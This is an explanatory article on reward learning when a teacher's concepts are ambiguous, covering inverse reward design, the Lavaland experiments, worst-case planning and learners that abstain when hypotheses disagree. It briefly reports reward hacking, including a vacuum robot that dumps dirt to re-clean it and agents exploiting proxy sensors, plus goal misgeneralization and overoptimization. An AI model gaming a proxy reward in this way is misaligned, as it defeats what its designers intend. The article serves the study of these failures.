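# Reward learning when the human teacher's concepts are ambiguous

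## How a reward is taught, and how a concept can be ambiguous

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent works out what a person wants from that person's instructions, demonstrations, choices or written rules, and then acts on the result. The person is called the teacher and the agent is called the learner. The learner tries to infer a reward function, which gives each state of the world, or each course of action, a number for how good it is.

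Programmers can also write the reward function by hand, and they often get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The reward the programmers write down is the proxy reward, and the one that captures what the teacher wants is the intended reward. In the paper's formulation, only the teacher knows the intended reward, and the learner receives whatever reward the teacher actually gets. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring that person coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

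### Behaviour as a noisy choice

To infer a reward function the learner needs a form for it and a theory of how the teacher behaves. The usual form is linear. A feature, φ, is a measurable aspect of behaviour, and each feature has a weight, w, that says how much it matters and in which direction. The reward is the weighted sum:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The four features are the arm's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright the cup is. Learning the reward then means learning the four weights.

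The usual theory of behaviour is that the teacher picks better options more often than worse ones, without being perfect:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The chance that the teacher chooses an option grows exponentially with its reward, and the learner scales the chances so that they add up to one. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher's behaviour follows the intended reward. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that she chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best option when β is large. Given one option worth 1 and another worth 0, she chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3.

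The same formula covers many kinds of teaching. To apply it, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, need only the set of options the person was choosing from and a translation of each option into robot behaviour. For a comparison, the options are the two routes on the screen, and for a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have shown. An instruction such as "do not go over the water" translates into the routes that obey it. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen a robot that stops over one that carries on. A written reward function also counts, as a choice among the ones its author might have written.

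The learner then applies Bayes' theorem. It starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights (the prior), multiplies each by the probability that a teacher with those weights would have behaved as she did, and rescales the products to get the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this update and notes that the posterior can be calculated exactly in only a few special cases, so working systems approximate it.

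A person's choice between options gives information only about how the options differ. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares routes across a small grid that has a rug in it. Every route reaches the goal, so her preference for a route around the rug is evidence about rugs but not about the goal.

### The drawing on the floor

Suppose a parent has taught a household robot to throw away "rubbish" by doing it while the robot watched. Everything she threw away was both on the floor and unwanted: sweet wrappers, torn envelopes, a broken pencil. The robot now finds her child's drawing on the floor. The reward is +1 for throwing away rubbish, −10 for throwing away something wanted, and 0 for leaving an item in place.

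Suppose also that the robot can tell that the child wants the drawing, but doesn't know what "rubbish" means. Throwing the drawing away is worth +1 if "rubbish" means whatever lies on the floor, but −10 if it means what nobody wants.

Both meanings fit the linear form. We can describe throwing an item away with three features: a constant 1, a feature that is 1 if the item was on the floor and 0 otherwise, and a feature that is 1 if nobody wants the item and 0 otherwise. The floor meaning has the weights (−10, 11, 0), and the unwanted meaning has the weights (−10, 0, 11). These weights give the following rewards for throwing an item away.

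| Item | If "rubbish" means "on the floor" | If "rubbish" means "unwanted" |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet wrapper on the floor | +1 | +1 |
| Favourite book on the shelf | −10 | −10 |
| Child's drawing on the floor | +1 | −10 |
| Sweet wrapper on the table | −10 | +1 |

If β = 1, the parent throws away a wrapper from the floor with probability 0.73 under either meaning. A learner that starts with a prior of one half for each meaning multiplies both halves by 0.73, rescales, and gets one half for each again. The posterior is still the same after a hundred wrappers, and a prior of 90 to 10 would likewise stay at 90 to 10. Watching the parent leave books on the shelf doesn't help either, because a book on the shelf is neither on the floor nor unwanted, so the two meanings agree about it.

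A single item of a new kind is more informative than the hundred wrappers. If the parent leaves the drawing where it is, the posterior probability of the floor meaning falls from 50 to 21 per cent, because that choice has a probability of 0.27 under the floor meaning and almost 1 under the unwanted meaning. If she throws away a wrapper from the table, the odds in favour of the unwanted meaning rise to about 16,000 to 1. The size of that figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that people almost never make a ten-point mistake, but her choice would favour the unwanted meaning even without it.

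"Rubbish" is here an ambiguous concept: the teaching so far fits two or more meanings that call for different actions.

### What it means to recover the intended reward

There are more than two candidates, because any weights of the form (−10, a, 11 − a) give every item from the old lessons its +1. The drawing then scores a − 10, which can be almost anything. Many algorithms still return a single answer. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the methods differ in how they choose one reward from all those that fit. A method that favours small weights would split the 11 evenly and score the drawing at −4.5. The robot would then leave the drawing alone, which may well be right, but it would do so because of the preference for small weights, not because of the teaching.

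Some of the surplus candidates are easy to dismiss. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good, so no demonstration can be a mistake. Under the noisy-choice model, a teacher with this reward would choose at random, so consistent choices are evidence against it. For example, ten wrappers thrown away in a row are about 45 times as probable under a reward of +1 as under a reward of zero. But the model cannot distinguish a careful teacher with mild preferences from a careless teacher with strong ones, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula.

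In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions would remain even with unlimited data, for several kinds of teaching. One example is a bonus that a robot gets for entering a room and loses on leaving. With a suitable adjustment for delay, the bonus changes the rewards but not the best course of action, so this kind of difference is harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider teaching sufficient for a given purpose when every reward function that fits the teaching leads to the same result for that purpose.

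By that standard, a learner has recovered the intended reward if its own reward function picks the same actions as the intended one in the situations it will meet, even if the numbers differ. For a robot that will only ever see wrappers on the floor, the two meanings of "rubbish" are equally good. They lead to different actions when the robot finds the drawing, so the learner's behaviour has to be tested in situations that the lessons did not contain.

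A situation can be new without containing a new kind of object. Suppose the robot tosses paper into a bin and hits it nine times in ten. If a hit is worth +2 and a miss −8, a throw is worth +1 on average. If a hit is worth 0 and a miss +10, a throw is also worth +1, so a parent who chooses only whether to throw would behave the same way under either set of values. If the robot gets a smaller bin that it hits half the time, a throw is worth −3 on the first set of values and +5 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when actions have different consequences in the new environment, a very broad class of teaching leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what an action leads to, as they do here, and the result does not hold in this strong form for simpler kinds of reward. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse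 Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that teaching from environments that work differently enough guarantees transfer to a new one, even though the reward stays partly unknown.

### Five sources of ambiguity

These results assume that the teacher behaves as the learner's model predicts, but the problem with the drawing arises even when that assumption holds. Even if the parent taught flawlessly, the wrappers would still fit two concepts, because in her lessons the objects on the floor were always the unwanted ones.

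*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine learning parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on photographs held back for testing but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to recognise brightness. Arbital, an online reference work, reverses the weather in its entry *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, which suggests that the story is not reliable history. The entry distinguishes learning the wrong concept from the more familiar problem of finding exactly where a concept's boundary lies. A learner that had settled on brightness could show its user one grey image after another, be told "not a tank" each time, and end up with a very precise brightness threshold without learning what a tank is.

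Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, produced the same confusion with a robot arm that should keep away from a laptop. A cup that did not matter stood beside the laptop. Corrections that pulled the arm away from the laptop also pulled it away from the cup, and none of the four models trained on them learned that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers instead kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of the four models learned something close to the true reward. They made all the corrections themselves, so the experiment is evidence about what information such an edit carries, not about whether ordinary users would think of making one. Adding language does not reliably resolve the ambiguity. *Masked IRL* (2025), which combines demonstrations with language, starts from the observation that real instructions are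 often ambiguous too.

Lessons can also reveal nothing about a feature, even if it varies freely in them, because the teacher was not attending to it. Some of the paper the parent threw away had handwriting on it and some did not. Perhaps handwriting does not matter to her, or perhaps she was in a hurry and did not look. Merker and colleagues describe the same problem with their coffee cup. A person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright moves it past the laptop at many different distances, and the robot cannot tell whether the person does not care about the distance or was not paying attention to it. The paper's model replaces the single β with one for each feature. When the β for a feature is near zero, every possible weight on that feature fits the demonstrations equally well. Such a feature is underspecified, meaning that it matters to the teacher but her demonstrations reveal little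 about it.

The teacher and learner may have different concepts. A parent teaching a robot may see a sheet of paper on the floor as a drawing. If the robot's only features are material, size and position, it will represent a drawing and a used envelope the same way, and no choice of reward weights will separate them. The teacher can also lack a distinction that the learner has. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes she knows it is a bicycle lane has to conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

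In other cases, the teacher and the robot share a clear concept, but the teacher can't tell what happened. The parent comes home to a bare floor and a closed bin. The drawing may be in the bin, or the child may have taken it upstairs. If she praises the robot, she is judging what she believes happened, but the formula interprets her praise as a judgment of what actually happened. A robot that had thrown the drawing away would therefore take her praise as evidence that drawings are rubbish. An event is ambiguous in this sense when the teacher must judge it but cannot identify it from what she sees. Such an event can mislead even a learner whose idea of "rubbish" matches hers exactly.

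Finally, the teacher may have no view to recover. Say the drawing is half finished and the child has not touched it for a month. The parent calls it rubbish when asked on Monday, but wants it kept when asked on Friday. Soares raises a related problem, how a system could act as intended when its operators have poor insight into their own goals. Those operators still have goals to discover. When the concept is unsettled, the teacher has no stable verdict on the case, yet the noisy-choice model assumes that fixed weights underlie everything she does. The model can only explain her two answers by a low β, as if one of them were a mistake, and a learner that relies on it will keep collecting answers to average out an error she never made.

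## Treating a written reward function as evidence

A written reward function gives the learner a number for every state, but the teacher chose those numbers with particular situations in mind, and in other situations they may carry no information about what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) therefore proposes that the learner treat the written function as evidence about the intended reward and interpret it in light of the situations she designed it for.

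In their example, the teacher is an engineer whose robot has to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then operates somewhere with lava. Its reward function returns a value for any input, including lava, but the engineer never chose the value for lava. A robot that takes that value literally may drive straight into the lava. Rewards learned from demonstrations can have the same defect. According to *GIFT* (2026), a robot may recover the right preference for the objects it trained with and still give arbitrary values to states that contain new objects.

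Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people understand each other. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the learner considers what other reward functions the teacher could have written, and how the robot would have behaved in training under each of them.

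### From a written reward to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the teacher's task as what they call the reward design problem, adapting earlier work by Singh and others. The problem consists of the intended reward, the training environment, the set of proxy rewards the teacher could write, and a description of how the robot behaves when it follows a given proxy. The teacher tries to write a proxy that makes the robot behave well in training, as judged by the intended reward. In inverse reward design, the learner infers the intended reward from the proxy she wrote, the alternatives, the training environment and the description of how the robot behaves under a given proxy.

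To do so it needs an assumption about how she chooses. The paper assumes that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | w\*) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·φ])

Here w\* stands for the intended weights, and E[w\*·φ] is the average intended reward of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows the proxy. The rationality parameter β now measures how good the teacher is at designing rewards. The proxy affects the right-hand side only through the training routes it produces, so two proxies that produce the same routes are equally likely.

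Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior over the intended weights:

P(w\* | proxy) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × E[w\*·φ]) / Z(w\*)

The normalising constant, Z(w\*), is the sum of exp(β × E[w\*·φ]) over every proxy that the teacher could have written.

Suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and that the teacher wrote nothing about lava, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of 0. The learner considers two possible intended rewards. Either lava is harmless, with a prior probability of 0.7, or each lava cell has a reward of −10, with a prior probability of 0.3. If the training map has no lava, then whatever proxy the teacher wrote, the robot's route has the same value under both candidates. The likelihood is therefore the same under both, and the posterior probabilities remain 0.7 and 0.3.

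The same written function would be strong evidence that lava is harmless if the training map had contained lava. Suppose the robot could reach the target in 4 steps across one lava cell or in 8 steps around it, and the teacher could have written a lava weight of either 0 or −10. A weight of 0 sends the robot across, and a weight of −10 sends it around. If lava is harmless, the route across has a true return of −4 and the route around −8, so at β = 1 she would write 0 with probability 0.98. If the true lava weight is −10, the route across has a return of −14, and she would write 0 with probability 0.0025. Seeing her write 0 therefore lowers the posterior probability that the true weight is −10 from 30 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

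### Computing the posterior

The learner has to divide by Z(w\*). If a candidate reward adds 100 to every route, exp(β × E[w\*·φ]) becomes much larger, but this does not help explain why the teacher preferred one proxy to another. Z(w\*) grows by the same factor, so the division cancels the increase.

The example had two proxies and two routes, so the sum had two terms. Real weights can take infinitely many values, and to compute each term the learner has to solve a planning problem to find what the robot would do under that proxy. It also has to compute a new sum for each candidate w\*. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable.

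Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans a route for each and adds up the terms for only those proxies. They found it helped to include the candidate under evaluation in the sample.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes the robot could take, and raises that sum to the power β. This turns the problem into ordinary learning from demonstrations. The learner works out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the teacher had demonstrated it β times. If β = 5, it counts as five demonstrations. The more skilled the learner assumes she is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts. If the training map had no lava, none of the demonstrations contains any, so the learner could not learn about lava even from 500 of them.

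Both forms of the method require a lot of computation because they solve planning problems during inference. The paper identifies this as an obstacle to using the method in complex environments. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, reports that his research cut the time for a related kind of Bayesian reward inference from days to a few minutes by first compressing images into a small number of learned features. However, his learner starts from ranked demonstrations, not a written reward function.

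### Whether to cross the lava

Once the robot has a posterior, it still needs a rule for choosing a route. Suppose it trained without lava and must now choose between the 4-step route and the 8-step route.

| Route | Lava is harmless (70%) | Lava costs 10 (30%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, across one lava cell | −4 | −14 | −7 | −14 |
| 8 steps, around the lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

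A planner that maximises the average reward crosses the lava. It would act the same way if the lava penalty were known to be 3, the average of the two weights, so the uncertainty the learner preserved has no effect. A planner that maximises the worst-case reward goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell defended the cautious planner in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research. Filan raised the standard view that an agent should maximise expected value. Hadfield-Menell replied that an average planner assigns the prior value to anything the teacher did not think about, and that from the robot's point of view the unknown terrain could as easily be a magic carpet as lava. He described caution as a way to build in the knowledge that some failures are catastrophic without specifying a prior for them. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more probable would not be enough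 if good and bad extremes were equally likely, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the prior would have to make the bad ones more likely.

In the gridworld in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), one place to seek and one place to avoid are each equally likely to be anywhere on the grid, so the possible rewards cancel out and every cell has an expected reward of zero. An average planner with only that prior has no reason to avoid any cell. In the lava example, an average planner would take the longer route once the probability that lava has a reward of −10 exceeded 40 per cent. Worst-case planning can therefore stand in for an unstated pessimistic prior, and it is only as reasonable as that pessimism.

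Worst-case planning also ignores probabilities. Suppose the posterior gave a 99 per cent probability to the new terrain being worth +100 and 1 per cent to its being worth −10. The worst case for crossing would still be −14, so the robot would go around. In practice, the planner uses a sample of weights from the posterior, and a sample of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of including a candidate with a probability of 1 per cent. Whether the robot collects the 100 would therefore depend largely on which weights were drawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. They expected follow-up questions to the teacher to solve this, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops.

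### Choosing a zero point

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and that he took a long time to find out why. It failed because the teaching never reveals the zero point of the reward.

Suppose we add 20 to the value of both routes in the case where lava costs 10. Crossing is now worth 6 and going around 12. The difference is still 6, so no choice by the teacher can distinguish the two versions. But the worst case for crossing is now −4, when lava is harmless, while the worst case for going around is still −8, so the cautious planner crosses the lava.

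To prevent this, the planner needs a reference point, an outcome with the same value under every candidate reward. In the table above, this was a route with no steps and no lava, which was worth 0 in both columns. The choice of reference point can change what the robot does. If going around is worth 0 under both candidates, then crossing is worth either +4 or −6, and the robot goes around. If crossing is worth 0 under both, then going around is worth either −4 or +6, and the robot crosses. In a choice between two options, the planner chooses the reference option unless the other is better under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell concluded that anyone who wants a system to act differently when it is uncertain has to specify what it should do instead.

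Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points. If the robot's initial state is worth 0, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the average features of the training behaviour are worth 0, it tries to behave as it did in training. In the third version, the planner compares each route with the others available under the same candidate reward. With the example's two routes, this is nearly the same as comparing each route with the best one. Crossing then falls short of the best route by 0 or 6, and going around falls short by 4 or 0, so the robot goes around. Adding 20 to a column doesn't change these differences or the robot's choice.

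Decision theorists call such a shortfall regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret for a different purpose, to train agents that might otherwise learn the wrong goal. Training may include few situations in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions, so an agent with the wrong goal does almost as well on average. Minimising the largest expected regret gives those situations more weight.

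In the comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the training features worked best, which they suspected was because their test maps resembled the training maps. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. They also compared two ways of finding the worst case. The planner can look for the one candidate that is worst for the whole route, or for the worst candidate at each cell separately. The cell-by-cell method was much more reliable, probably because it needs only one sampled candidate that penalises lava and another that penalises some other terrain, whereas the whole-route method needs a single sampled candidate that penalises everything bad at once.

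Language-model training also needs a reference point. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses reference answers, such as answers that users have marked as good, and its protection depends on those answers being reasonably good on average. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shifts each of several reward estimates by its average over answers in the training data, then takes the lowest.

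### The Lavaland experiments

To test the whole method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared the fraction of test runs in which the robot touched lava when it used inverse reward design and when it followed the written reward literally.

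In the easier experiments, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain type, including lava, and the researchers picked the proxy at random. One version tested side effects, as in the example above. Another tested reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy without doing what the teacher wants. In that version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. Putting weights on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the learner could not tell which one the teacher meant to use. The cautious planner headed for targets that registered on both sensors.

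In the harder experiments, the robot no longer saw terrain labels. It saw each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The teacher had forgotten that lava might exist, and her intended scores were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and applied the scores to its output.

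Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the easier experiments, for both side effects and reward hacking. Results were similar with raw observations, even though the robot had no feature for lava. Classifier features made the task much harder for every method. A classifier with only three labels must assign one of them to lava. When that label is "target", a robot that takes the written reward literally heads for the lava. Inverse reward design also does worse, because its candidate rewards apply to the labels, which omit much of what made lava look unusual.

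These results show that the method can detect what the training maps left undetermined about the intended reward. They are weaker evidence that it produces useful robots. The experiment counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, and none of the test maps contained a good surprise that a cautious robot might have missed. The teachers were also simulated, and the researchers knew the intended reward. When 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), there was no true reward to compare against, so the evaluation counted seven kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as collisions and driving off the track.

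### What the learner has to know about the teacher

The posterior can only favour rewards that the learner considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents each terrain by its red, green and blue values. In their pictures the lava is red, the grass green and the target yellow. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so a weighted sum of the three values that penalises pure red and pure green must penalise yellow too. No such linear reward fits what the teacher wants, so the learner will spread its belief over rewards that are all wrong.

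The assumption about how teachers choose proxies has some support from practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports what researchers said when asked how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. Researchers behind eight publications answered, and all of them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour was satisfactory. A reward designed this way carries information about what counts as good behaviour in training.

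A written reward function also reflects how it was written. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that they fitted them too closely to the learning algorithm they were using. The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, although the algorithm maximises total reward. For instance, a teacher might give +0.1 for each step on dirt and a single +1 at the target, and overlook that eleven steps back and forth on the dirt earn more than reaching the target. Inverse reward design allows for a teacher who sometimes picks a worse proxy by chance, but not for one who makes the same kind of mistake every time, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026) criticise reward inference more broadly for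 assuming specific models of human behaviour, when people may plan badly or act to communicate a goal.

The learner must also know how the teacher trained the robot, and that information is often missing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* closely examined ten papers and found that only one fully described its reward function, the discount on later rewards, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run.

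Even a complete record of the training environment may differ from what the teacher had in mind. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to press the switch that leads to a safe state, but is mistaken about which switch does. They prove that in such cases there may be no reward function that produces the right result both in the world as she believes it to be and in the real one. They take this to rule out methods that look for a single true reward. Their example depends on the robot being unable to act once it reaches an end state, so that only pressing a switch can earn a reward. If the reward could depend on the end state itself, "+1 for safe" would be correct whichever switch leads there. A learner that does not know about her mistake will still misread a reward for pressing the wrong switch.

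Mechergui and Sreedharan's method infers which states the teacher expects the robot to visit or avoid, and asks her when it cannot satisfy all of those expectations. They compared it with a version of inverse reward design on small grids where the teacher had false beliefs about the layout. That version violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the task, while their method violated none. On the grids where the difference was largest, their method needed about 12 questions. However, their version of inverse reward design left out the posterior, so the comparison is little evidence of how the full method would have done.

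Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that people choose training environments partly to show what they care about, and the model doesn't account for this. A steep staircase in a teacher's training course, for example, suggests that stairs matter. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes it easier to use many environments by letting the teacher write a separate reward for each one and combining the rewards into a single posterior. But the method then plans with the average reward, which removes the caution that kept the robot out of the lava.

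### Worst-case planning without a posterior

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan for the worst case, but without using a posterior. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the intended reward have a known correlation, r, over the situations that policy visits. They then plan for the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy. To set the zero point, they give every candidate reward the same average and spread under the reference policy.

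They prove that, compared with the reference policy, a new policy improves the intended reward by at least

r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(D − A²)

where A is the new policy's average proxy reward and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. The proxy reward is scaled so that it averages 0 under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 1. For a policy with A = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 if r = 0.9. If r = 0.4, the guarantee is −0.52, and the cautious choice would be to keep the reference policy, which scores 0. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. Outside them the correlation places no limit on the intended reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, as it is for lava.

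Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and on language-model training. It achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy. This is expected because the new method optimises the worst case, and its returns on the true reward were only competitive. A more independent test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. But the worst-case scores exclude any run that entered a situation the reference policy had never visited, so they do not show how the method would perform in such situations, as in the lava example.

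The correlation is a guess. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it, so they searched over values and used the one that gave the best worst-case return. They also developed a version for linear rewards with known features, which avoids some needless caution by ruling out implausible worst cases. When the evaluation included features missing from the proxy, such as the political cost in the pandemic simulation, the linear version lost much of its advantage, while the general version did almost as well as before.

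## Noticing that a concept is ambiguous

A cautious planner avoids lava without working out what it would need to know about lava. But a learner must identify the distinction that the lessons did not settle before it can ask its teacher a useful question.

### A legend about tanks

The usual illustration is a tank classifier that learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones, though it probably never existed. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story that go back to 1992. They differ in almost every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or differences in film development. None leads back to a report of the original work, and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose 1992 version seems to have spread the story, introduced it as a legend.

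The tank story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The speaker had a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin pointed out that the picture with the tanks was sunny and the one without them was cloudy, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

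Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it then does worse on untreated patients.

Someone looking at the tank photographs might notice that several concepts fit them. According to Arbital, she might then ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", or produce new pictures that show the difference. The entry calls these alternatives inductive ambiguities because induction means generalising from examples.

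Arbital contrasts noticing ambiguities with active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples that its teacher labels. The learner with the grey images did this and never found out about tanks. But an active learner whose hypotheses included both brightness and tanks could resolve the ambiguity with one label, by asking about a tank in the other kind of weather, so the hard part is coming up with both hypotheses.

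The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, made noticing ambiguity the first of eight topics in its 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to train a system to detect cases that its training data do not settle, and to consult a person only about those. They wanted a guarantee that after some period the system would make no significant mistakes.

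Existing methods fell short of that. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. A set with several answers suggests ambiguity, but one miss in twenty is too many when a single error could be disastrous. A Bayesian classifier will be uncertain about a tank in unfamiliar weather only if it has a variable for whether the light matters. Most guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the old ones, but the system's own behaviour can change the cases it has to classify, since an army that hears about the classifier may start disguising its tanks.

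### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already proposed a framework with the kind of guarantee the agenda asked for. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each round has three steps.

1. The learner receives a case, which an opponent may have chosen to cause trouble.
2. It either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know".
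3. If it predicted, the answer must be right to within a set tolerance, and a single bad prediction makes the whole run a failure. If it output "I don't know", it sees the answer, possibly with some noise, and can learn from it.

The probability of a failed run has to stay below a chosen limit. There is also a limit on how often the learner may output "I don't know", so it cannot succeed by never answering.

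The simplest algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer for a case, the learner gives that answer. If their predictions differ, the learner outputs "I don't know", sees the right answer and deletes the hypotheses that predicted a wrong one. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with 90 hypotheses asks at most 89 questions. With the two meanings of "rubbish", the robot would throw away wrappers from the floor without asking, ask about the drawing, and never need to ask again.

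The number of hypotheses can also be infinite. Any weights of the form (−10, a, 11 − a) fitted the parent's lessons about rubbish. Suppose she answers questions with exact scores. A wrapper on the floor has the features (1, 1, 1) and scores +1, and a book on the shelf has (1, 0, 0) and scores −10. The learner cannot build the drawing's features, (1, 1, 0), by adding and subtracting multiples of those two, so it doesn't know the drawing's score and asks. If she answers −10, it can work out the score of a wrapper on the table without another question, because

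(1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0)

and the score must therefore be 1 − 10 + 10 = +1. With d features and exact answers, such a learner never asks more than d questions.

A learner that fits a single set of weights cannot detect the gap. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent that guesses the costs of different roads keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers one that costs 12. Their learner identifies one road's cost as unknown, provisionally treats that road as free, and tries it. The cautious robot did the opposite with lava. The framework identifies what is unknown, but whether to explore, avoid or ask is a separate decision.

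The guarantee can require many examples. If answers are noisy, the learner has to average over many of them. For example, by the formula that Li and colleagues use, it needs 185 tosses to estimate how often a coin comes up heads to within 0.1, with a 5 per cent chance of failure. Some concepts require many examples even without noise. Suppose a concept picks out a single combination of 20 yes-or-no properties. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" every time until it is wrong once. But *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out that a learner that must be certain may have to see all but one of the combinations, which here is more than a million cases.

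A more serious problem arises when the right concept is not among the hypotheses. Suppose the parent puts old newspapers in a recycling box, but the robot has considered only the floor meaning and the unwanted meaning. Under both meanings, an unwanted newspaper on the floor is rubbish, so the robot throws it away without asking. The robot sees the right answer only after it says "I don't know", so the procedure would not reveal the error. If the parent happened to correct it, the robot would learn that none of its hypotheses fitted, but not which concept was missing.

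Li and colleagues left this case open. Szita and Szepesvári later developed a version in which the truth can lie outside the set of hypotheses. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), their learner must know in advance a limit on how far the truth is from the nearest hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues warn that even then, the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of features. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* drops the requirement that the questions end and treats declining to answer as a reasonable long-term policy. A household robot that followed this policy would never stop asking the parent questions.

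### Training classifiers to disagree

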